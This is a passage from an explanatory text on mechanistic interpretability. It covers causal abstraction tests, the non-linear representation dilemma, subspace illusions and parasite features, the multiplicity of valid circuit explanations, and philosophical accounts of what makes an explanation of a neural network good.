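| Identity of the leftmost object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both matches, using groups of neurons without rotation | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In layer 1, the network has separate subspaces for the two matches, and changing either one has the effect the algorithm predicts. This is mostly no longer true by layer 2, presumably because the network has begun to combine the two matches. The search without rotation found almost none of the structure. Even the arrangement of neurons closest to the learned rotation scored only 0.73.

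The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to learn the rotation. The low scores for the leftmost object are a useful control, since the same procedure on the same network could not make that algorithm fit. Another control used networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search did not improve the score in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A high score is therefore more convincing in a small layer than in a very large one.

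### A perfect score for a variable that is not there

A subspace can pass the test for a relation even if the network has not yet computed the relation. Suppose a layer of the equality network only copied the input. Swapping its copy of the left pair would change the answer exactly as swapping $B_1$ would, because the left pair determines $B_1$. The researchers therefore trained another rotation inside the subspace for the left match, to see whether part of it stored the identity of the leftmost object. The score was 0.51, which is chance level. This is good evidence that the layer holds the relation itself and has dropped the identities of the objects.

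The same check gave the opposite result for a version of BERT trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the changed word in the first sentence implies its replacement and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

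In layer 9, distributed alignment search found subspaces for both variables with a score of 1.00. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of 0.98. BERT was storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed their relation. The algorithm fits by the definition of causal abstraction, but a researcher who reports only the first score would miss that "BERT represents the relation between the words" is a misleading description of that layer.

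### When the match is imperfect

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers accept approximate abstraction and report the score. This raises a difficulty about mistakes. Suppose a trained equality network matches the algorithm except on one pair of different objects. That pair puts the hidden layer in the state that a matching pair normally produces, so the network gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents the pair as matching.

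However, we could write a more complicated algorithm that counts this pair as matching by definition. It would fit the network perfectly, and the network's hidden state would then count as accurate. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well, for example because it is simpler. Causal abstraction makes this choice explicit but doesn't determine which algorithm we should prefer. The same problem arose with the frog, because "fly or drifting seed" fits the firing of its nerve fibre better than "fly" does.

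### A rival circuit

Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which their definition seems too generous. Their rival circuit has the same inputs and answers as the algorithm, but different intermediate variables:

$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2.$$

$D_2$ computes the overall answer directly from the four objects, and $C$ copies it. $D_1$ records whether the left pair matches, but nothing depends on it, so setting it to 0 leaves the answer unchanged. In the algorithm, setting $B_1$ to 0 reverses the answer. If we match $B_1$ to $D_1$ without re-describing the circuit, the two models give different answers after this intervention.

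We can translate the circuit by keeping $D_1$ as $B_1$ and defining $B_2$ as $[D_1 = D_2]$. This loses no information, because we can recover $D_2$ as $[B_1 = B_2]$. It also makes $B_2$ correctly represent whether the right pair matches. For instance, if the left pair matches and the overall answer is "no", the right pair must differ, and $[1 = 0]$ is 0. In these variables, the circuit's equations are the same as the algorithm's.

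An intervention on $B_1$ is now a more complicated operation on the original circuit. To set $B_1$ to 0, we fix $D_1$ at 0 and replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that gives 1 if the right pair differs and 0 if it matches. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), this makes $D_2$ and the answer 1, as the algorithm predicts. If we have already set $B_2$, the new rule for $D_2$ is a constant. With these adjustments, we can change $B_1$ without disturbing $B_2$ and set the two in either order, so the translated variables behave like separate parts.

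So the circuit implements the algorithm by Geiger and colleagues' definition, if we allow this translation. They accept this result because they think a causal explanation should let us control the system and work out what would have happened if things had been different. The translated circuit lets us do both perfectly. They also accept that many people will feel the circuit doesn't really work this way. They attribute this feeling to a different requirement, that an algorithm should be a good explanation, for instance by predicting what happens with new kinds of object.

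This separation is reasonable, but it means that an implementation claim tells us less about representation. In the hand-built network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ together can represent whether the right pair matches, since they carry that information and the output depends on them. In the rival circuit, $D_1$ carries the information about the left pair but has no effect. Geiger and colleagues identify the vehicle here with the operations that put the circuit into the condition of representing a match, because they say it can't be a set of states. Such operations are very different from the neurons and directions that researchers usually call features.

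Whether the rival circuit counts depends on which translations we allow. Suppose $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two neurons, and we allow only linear changes of variables, with one new coordinate for $B_1$ and one for $B_2$. Swapping in a value of $B_1$ then moves the state in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends only on the change in $B_1$'s coordinate.

In the state (0, 0), the left pair differs and the right pair matches. In the state (1, 0), the left pair matches and the right pair differs. Swapping $B_1$ from either state into the other should turn the answer from "no" to "yes", so both swaps must raise $D_2$. But the two swaps shift the state by equal amounts in opposite directions, so they can't both raise $D_2$, and no rotation or other linear map of the two neurons will work.

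With linear translations, the definition separates the rival circuit from the trained network in which distributed alignment search found the two matches. With arbitrary translations, it no longer separates them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation aligns the two. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore informative only if the researcher also states which translations were allowed.

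## How causal tests can mislead

An interchange intervention is convincing because it changes a network's state and checks a prediction about the output. But the researcher also chooses how to describe that state, using an alignment map, and often trains the map until the predictions come true. Success can then depend more on the map than on the network. A theorem even shows that for any network and any algorithm, some alignment map matches the two. Philosophers debated a similar claim decades earlier.

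### Rocks, walls and unrestricted maps

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is in a slightly different physical state each minute, because its surroundings keep affecting it. If we label its states in minutes one and three "A" and its states in minutes two and four "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules had the program's structure. If this is right, saying that a brain or a network runs a particular program gives us no information about it.

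Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock's labels, unlike the automaton's rules, don't cover states that the automaton never entered. He granted that this requirement is too weak by itself, because an object that records its inputs and has a spare dial could meet it for any automaton with the same outputs. His definition therefore also requires separate parts of the object to match the parts of the program's state. A rock is very unlikely to have such parts by accident.

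Causal abstraction seems to meet both requirements, since interventions test what would have happened, and each variable has its own part of the network. But an alignment map re-describes the activations first, so the parts no longer have to be neurons or any other physical pieces. The 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that this freedom brings back the old problem. It has five conditions:

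1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has activation vectors that would make the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

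Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for language models. They prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition. The third can fail in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

The equality task from the previous section illustrates the proof. The algorithm has a variable $B_1$ for whether the left pair matches. By the second condition, a layer's activations determine the input, so a map can re-encode them as the value of $B_1$ and a code for the whole input. For (1, 1, 0, 1), $B_1$ is 1. If we set it to 0 and keep the code, we get a combination that no real input produces, because the code is for an input whose left pair matches. The map can therefore send this combination to any unused activation vector. We choose one that makes the network answer "yes", which is the algorithm's answer after this change.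 The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists.

Doing this for every combination gives a map that passes every test. The map contains the algorithm's answers, so the network only has to be able to output "yes" and "no". The spare coordinate that holds the code plays much the same role as the input record in Chalmers's example.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They repeated the equality experiments, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps alongside the usual linear ones. With linear maps, the score for the two-match algorithm fell in the deeper layers, as it had before. With the more powerful maps, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The finding that only the first layer keeps the two matches separate therefore depends on assuming linear maps. In the first layer of an untrained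 network, the most complex maps gave a score of over 80%.

They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the powerful maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the experiment covers a case that the proof doesn't. An untrained model can't identify the right name, so the map must have learned much of how to do so.

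In one experiment, the maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and say their theorem doesn't show that such a map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing on held-out data isn't enough, though, since maps also scored highly on held-out examples in untrained networks. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in some way that matters, as new names do.

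Restricting the map to linear functions also avoids the theorem, but it can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks. Allowing non-linear maps can make the test trivial to pass. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on how complex a probe may be.

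The largest Pythia model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the first step, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues feel that this favours the linear map but say they can't justify that formally. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so linear maps may learn part of the task too. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

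### Subspace illusions

Most researchers use linear maps, often to find a single direction whose value they can swap between inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can succeed even when the network doesn't use the direction.

A swap changes the output only if the two inputs have different positions along the direction and if moving along it affects later layers. These properties can come from two unrelated directions at right angles. One of them, $v_{\text{disconnected}}$, distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on anything later. The other, $v_{\text{dormant}}$, could change the output, but has the same value on both inputs. The direction halfway between them has both properties:

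$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}).$$

Suppose a layer's state is $(x, y)$, and the model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The number $x$ is 1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second, but no later layer uses it. The number $y$ is 0 for both, and the model would answer "Paris" if $y$ were 1. Along the direction $v$, which is about $(0.71, 0.71)$, the states $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have positions 0.71 and −0.71. Changing the Colosseum state's position to 0.71 adds $(1, 1)$ to the state, which becomes $(0, 1)$, and the model answers "Paris". If we instead copy the whole state from the first sentence, we get $(1, 0)$ and the model still answers "Rome", so the swap along $v$ isn't good evidence that the layer stores the landmark's city there.

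Such cases can easily arise in a transformer's MLP layers. Their neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns a long list of activations into a shorter vector, so changes along many directions, which make up the matrix's null space, have no effect. On the task with the two names, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to record the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites scores of 46.7% for swapping along that direction and −8% for swapping the whole layer, on a measure of how far the answer moved.

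The same mathematics may explain why researchers can change what a model says about a landmark with a very simple edit to one layer's weights, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit too can work by activating a dormant direction.

The layer may really have two subspaces carrying the information, whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along contains such a direction. They don't reject the method. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the order of the names that held up in further experiments on how the model uses it.

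### When the null space is harmless

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can lie partly in the null space (the directions that later layers ignore) and still be the one the network uses, a reply that Sutter and colleagues summarise.

Suppose a layer writes grammatical number along the same diagonal, giving $(1, 1)$ for plural subjects and $(-1, -1)$ for singular ones, and later layers read only $y$. Half of the diagonal's squared length is still in the null space. But if we replace only the singular state's $y$ with the plural one, the state becomes $(-1, 1)$ and the verb becomes plural. In the landmark example, swapping only $y$ does nothing, because $y$ is 0 for both sentences. So Wu and colleagues are right that using the null space is not itself a fault. The illusion arises when the part of the direction that affects the output doesn't differ between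 the inputs until someone intervenes.

### Parasite features

In the illusion, one of the two directions is inactive on ordinary inputs, but a parasite feature can combine two active directions. In the earlier example, combining the neuron that represents a subject's gender but connects to nothing with the model's real direction for number seemed to show that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

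In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such a match whenever three conditions hold:

- **Steering.** Some direction controls the output. The network gives one answer when a state's position along it is above a threshold $t$, and the other answer when it is below $-t$.
- **Discrimination.** Some other direction separates two groups of inputs, with one group above $d$ and the other below $-d$.
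- **Separation.** The groups are narrow enough relative to the distances involved:

$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{m + t}{2d}.$$

Here $g$ is the smallest distance between any state and the steering threshold, $w$ is the greatest distance between two members of the same group along the discriminating direction, and $m$ is the largest absolute position of any state along the steering direction.

The proof uses a map that reads one direction and writes along the other. When a swap changes the gender position by some amount, the map moves the number position by $c$ times that amount. Suppose masculine subjects have gender positions between −1.1 and −0.9, and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. All the subjects are singular, with number positions between −0.6 and −0.5. Let $d = 0.8$ and $t = 0.1$. The left side of the inequality is then $0.4/0.2 = 2$ and the right side is $0.7/1.6 \approx 0.44$, so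 any $c$ between these values works.

With $c = 1$, a swap between two masculine subjects moves the number position by at most 0.2, so the state stays on the singular side. A swap from a feminine subject into a masculine one moves it by at least 1.8, to 1.2 or higher, which produces a plural verb. The map therefore creates a connection between gender and the verb that the network doesn't have. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the change in this way. Rotations can still produce parasites, but only under stricter conditions, one of which is that the groups are further apart.

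### Gender agreement and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map to make pythia-1b produce singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones. All the subjects were singular, so no competent model of English should follow this rule. Rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates had strong effects across layers. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently.

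They then moved states to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded the model's preferred verb at each one. The original sentences differed by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. In the plane for real number agreement, however, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model chose the matching verbs.

The second experiment is more worrying because its variable is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and a public benchmark had suggested that it might compute the sum of the units, the sum of the tens and a carry variable. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the model uses this variable, replacing the first carry with the second should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations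 alone couldn't align the model with the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

Three results suggest that this match is a parasite. The plane had the same crossed layout as the one in the gender task. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the plane from the residual stream, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes gave 99.12% on average. They also trained maps of the same kind to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Llama probably doesn't have a variable that adds 7 when the units carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence for a carry variable.

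This last result seems the most persuasive of the three, because the deletion is harder to interpret. Other parts of a model can compensate for a missing component, so Sutter and colleagues say the small drop doesn't fully establish that the plane is unused. The drop is about two and a half times the ±0.13 points they report for the random planes, so the model may use the plane a little. They couldn't run the same test for gender agreement, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

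Sutter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Finding a parasite doesn't show that the proposed variable is absent, since Llama might represent the carry non-linearly. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, but they don't define independence exactly for a network and give only conditions they believe are sufficient. The flexible maps again did better than the rotations on gender agreement in Qwen2-1.5B, but the two did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium, and the researchers don't know whether the rotations found parasites in that model.

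### Many explanations for one network

Matches that don't reflect how the network works are one problem. Another is that several explanations might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would leave only one explanation if a researcher could check every candidate. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different latents, but that disagreement could come from their training. An exhaustive search removes this possibility.

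They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one search, they tested each part of the network alone and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, which they call circuits. They then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. In the other search, they started from an algorithm and looked for every group of neurons that passed the interchange test perfectly.

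| What the searches found | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit readings in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments with either of two algorithms | 159 |

There are so many readings partly because one neuron can fit several gates. Suppose a neuron adds the two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count values above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only values above 1.5. When a layer has two such neurons, we can call the first OR and the second AND, or the reverse, and the behavior of later neurons is consistent with either labeling.

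Some of these differences are unimportant, but others change the algorithm. XOR can be written as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two formulas need different intermediate variables. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms against the XOR network, and both aligned perfectly with it in more than one place.

They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true number of readings is higher, because the search left out the largest circuits and any gate that spans several neurons.

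Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This makes sense, since XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), and an explanation of a network that does more has more behavior to match. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so its number of explanations is unknown. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

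One reply is that a single explanation isn't necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues also note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on the ground that its explanations allow prediction and control. This reply would justify accepting two circuit explanations that agree about every relevant intervention, but not using one to say which neurons the network depends on if the other names different neurons. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

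### Controls

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place, a control that requires no training. If we divide a state into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the landmark example, swapping along $(0.71, 0.71)$ raises $y$ by 1, swapping along $(0.71, -0.71)$ lowers it by 1, and swapping both leaves $y$ unchanged.

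Changing a model's state along a learned direction often has a larger effect than replacing the whole state or input. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search, which learns such directions, typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards larger effects without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of the real input, the excess mostly disappeared across fourteen models.

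This control would also catch the gender parasite. The whole state for "The woman next to the counter" contains a singular subject, so copying it into the sentence about the man leaves the verb as "is". The control doesn't help with the carry variable, because copying the whole state for 18 + 11 would probably copy the rest of that sum too. It can also give too low a figure when a researcher swaps only one position. In one of the film reviews, two words expressed the sentiment, and swapping either word's state moved the answer about half as far as swapping both.

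| Result | What it rules out | Controls | Weakness of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm | Treating the existence of a match as evidence | Fix the kind of map in advance; try it on an untrained copy; test on new kinds of input | No agreed way to choose the kind of map |
| Subspace illusions | Treating a successful swap as proof that the network uses the direction | Swap the whole state; swap only the part that later layers read | Real variables whose effects cancel would also fail |
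| Parasite features | Treating linear maps as safe | Delete the subspace; train the same kind of map to produce an absurd effect | Other parts of the network may compensate for the deletion |
| Many explanations pass | Treating an explanation that passes as the only one | Look for rivals and test them where their predictions differ | A complete search is possible only in tiny networks |

Some earlier results hold up better than others. The equality network passed two of these controls. The search didn't improve the score in small untrained networks, and it couldn't make the algorithm based on the leftmost object fit. Yao and colleagues tested their account of agreement in pythia-1b by swapping whole neurons and an attention head, without a learned direction, so illusions and parasites are less of a threat. Rival explanations are still possible.

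## When an explanation of model behaviour is good enough

An explanation can pass all the controls for illusions and parasites and still not help people understand what a network does. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what makes a true account a good explanation. Each of their main answers has problems when applied to a system that researchers know well.

### Parts, activities and organisation

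Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that biologists often explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism. A mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and an organisation that makes them produce the phenomenon regularly. For example, when an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in and the cell releases chemicals that bind to the next cell. Listing the cells, the calcium and the chemicals without the order of events would not explain how a signal passes from one cell to the next.

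Yao and colleagues explain number agreement in pythia-1b with 18 neurons and one attention head. A full description of the mechanism would also specify which of these register the subject's number, which carry it to the position before the verb, and in what order. In 2007 Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism: changing the part should change the phenomenon, and bringing about the phenomenon should change the part. The gender neuron in the thought experiment about parasite features fails this test, because changing it never changes the verb.

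In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods would lead to the same understanding. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors running three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated the games as the chip's behaviours.

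Jonas and Kording removed each of the chip's transistors in turn. Somewhat under half of the removals made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only one or two. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, that the game's program happens to rely on. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the removals that it is a transistor for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although no transistor directly handles brightness. Their methods found structure in the data, but not the registers, arithmetic unit and instructions that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

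A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs passes Craver's test in both directions, because removing it stops the game and starting the game changes its state. But the experiment didn't test a hypothesis about how the chip is organised. Someone who suspected that the chip adds numbers could have given it pairs of numbers and looked for transistors whose removal makes the sums wrong. The study is therefore better evidence against collecting ablation results without a proposed algorithm than against interventions in general. A chip differs from a brain or a trained network, but its designers gave it clearly separated parts, which should have made the task easier.

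### Three accounts of one multiplication

Researchers had a detailed hypothesis that the network that adds $a$ and $b$ modulo 113 multiplies their sines and cosines to get those of the sum. But its neurons only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero, so none of them can multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues checked every possible input and showed that the output of the layer of neurons matches the products, but not how the layer produces them. Machamer, Darden and Craver called an account with a gap like this a sketch.

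*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the formulas for adding angles as a pattern of multiplications and additions that the model can encode directly in its weights. But a weight multiplies an activation by a constant, and the formulas require multiplying two quantities that both change with the input, such as $\cos(wa)$ and $\cos(wb)$. This gap is easy to overlook, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still credits the original work with having "fully reverse-engineered" the algorithm.

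A later proposal filled the gap with the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

For $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.5$, this gives $0.3025 - 0.0025 = 0.30$. Neurons can approximate a square with a few joined straight lines, so a network could multiply this way. Craver distinguishes accounts of how a mechanism could work from accounts of how it actually works, and this one turned out to be only the first kind.

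*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the layer instead approximates an integral. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies a simpler network in which the idea is easier to see. Each neuron has a frequency $w$ and two phases, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, which shift its waves along. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(wa+\phi_1) + \cos(wb+\phi_2))$ and adds this amount, multiplied by $\cos(wc+\phi_1+\phi_2)$, to the score of each possible answer $c$. One neuron's contribution is a poor guide to the answer. But if many neurons have phases spread evenly around the circle, their average contribution approaches

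$$\frac{1}{4\pi^2}\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{2\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa+\phi_1)+\cos(wb+\phi_2)\big)\cos(wc+\phi_1+\phi_2)\,d\phi_1\,d\phi_2 = \frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs, multiplied by about 0.135. A finite layer approximates the integral as thin strips approximate the area under a curve. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that with random phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

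This account predicts that removing more neurons will make the scores less exact, and that removing all the neurons whose phases lie in one part of the circle will do more damage than removing the same number spread evenly. The original account, which treats the layer as a single unit, makes no prediction about either.

Checking every input also becomes impossible as the task grows. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, but about 100 million modulo 10,007. *Modular addition without black-boxes* raises this objection to a study that described a related network by enumeration, and adds that the description does not compress the layer, because it amounts to a list of the layer's outputs. The original account of the addition network is still correct, and is good enough for someone who only wants to know which quantities the layer computes.

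### What-if questions and the choice of variables

The central idea of interventionism, which James Woodward developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is to compare explanations by the questions they can answer. On this view, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, and an explanation is better the more we can learn from it about what would happen if things were different. This fits how researchers work with networks, but it takes a list of variables as given, and the same network can be described with several such lists.

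Transformers that learn multiplication modulo a prime show the difficulty. Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that such networks use all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure, unlike networks that learn addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes the difference to the choice of variables. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the non-zero numbers: $3^1$ to $3^6$ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get $3^5$, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. If researchers label each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the network's apparently disorderly frequencies show the familiar clock pattern.

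Relabelling loses no information, so anyone who can answer a what-if question with the exponents can in principle answer it with the original numbers. Interventionism alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the description in terms of exponents, though nearly everyone would find it more illuminating.

Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality can help us choose between explanations. A cause should include no detail that the effect didn't need, so if a pigeon pecks at anything red, the target's being red is a better cause of the pecking than its being scarlet. A cause can also be too broad, as when we say the pigeon pecked because the target was coloured, which leaves out that the colour had to be red.

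If a model writes "are" whenever its position along the number direction is positive, the proportional cause of its writing "are" is that the position was positive. It would be too specific to cite the exact position, 0.53, or the subject, "keys". But if we want to explain why the model gave "are" a probability of exactly 0.81, the exact position may be the proportional cause. We therefore have to choose which effect to explain before we can use proportionality to decide how much detail to include.

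Laura Franklin-Hall argued in 2016 that proportionality doesn't always succeed even then. Suppose a researcher uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so "scarlet" counts as exactly specific enough. If we instead require the variable to cover every possibility, and tickling the pigeon's chin also makes it peck, the most proportional cause is "a red target or a tickle". This is the same problem as the frog's "fly or drifting seed". Measures such as effective information, which researchers use to look for causal emergence, also score groupings by their effects, whether or not the grouped states have anything else in common.

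### A complete trace of the arithmetic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself. A chatbot also includes software that picks a token from the network's probabilities or calls other tools, and an explanation of that software doesn't count.
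- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. An account of a pen falling off a desk because the ether pushed it fails this condition, because there is no ether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

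These conditions exclude some useful work. Varma and colleagues' theory that an efficient circuit displaces a memorising one correctly predicted two new effects, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi class it as not ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised measure. They accept that explanations outside the definition can be useful. The conditions define which explanations belong to a field and don't rank the explanations within it.

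Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), makes the point with what they call the straightforward explanation, a record of every calculation the network performs on an input. For the tiny network that checks whether both of its inputs are 1, the record for the input (0, 1) is short:

$$h_1 = 0.94 \times 0 - 0.34 \times 1 = -0.34, \qquad h_2 = 0.34 \times 0 + 0.94 \times 1 = 0.94,$$
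$$h_1 + h_2 - 1.8 = -1.2.$$

The total is negative, so the answer is "false". This trace meets all four conditions because it concerns only the network, every number in it is a real activation or weight, each step causes the next, and anyone could find a wrong entry by redoing the sum. But you can't tell from it that the network computes "and", or what the answer would be for (1, 1).

In the modular addition network, just the step from 512 neurons to 113 answers takes 57,856 multiplications if we combine the weights between them into one table. The trace for 40 + 90 would not show how the network computes 41 + 90, so a researcher would need 12,769 traces to cover the task.

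### What the virtues add

To rank explanations that meet the conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw up a list of virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They hold that these properties make an explanation more likely to be true, as well as more pleasing. The trace has some of them and lacks others:

| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fitting the observations | Yes |
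| Precision | Predictions that rule out most outcomes | Yes |
| Consistency | No contradictions | Yes |
| Unification and co-explanation | Connecting separate observations | No |
| Simplicity | Being short | No |
| Fruitfulness | Success on observations that its makers didn't have | No |
| Being hard to vary | No small change that would make it better | No |
| Lawfulness | Use of general principles | No |

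Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. They give formulas for several of the virtues. Co-explanation, for example, measures how much better an explanation $E$ predicts observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together than one at a time:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

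Suppose an explanation implies that a single variable determines the verb in two sentences, and gives a 50% chance that the model sets that variable correctly. The verbs will then be both right or both wrong, so the chance that both are right is 50%. That chance would be only 25% if each verb had an independent 50% chance of being right, so the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. A list of separate facts about the two sentences would score 0.

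An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity. For example, adding "except in sentences about zebras" to a rule for choosing verbs makes the rule longer without improving its fit, so the original rule is better. Sparse autoencoders give explanations that are easier to vary, because some of their latents have little effect on the model's output. Someone could change what those latents do without making predictions about the output much worse.

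Simplicity is harder to measure, because the most obvious measures disagree. Take the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, all equally common. If we count active latents, one merged latent for each combination is simpler than separate latents for colours and shapes, because each input activates one latent instead of two. If we count bits, the separate latents are simpler. Naming one of nine merged latents takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and naming a colour and a shape takes the same, $2 \times \log_2 3$, but describing six directions takes fewer bits than describing nine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from counting active latents to measuring description length prevented unwanted feature splitting.

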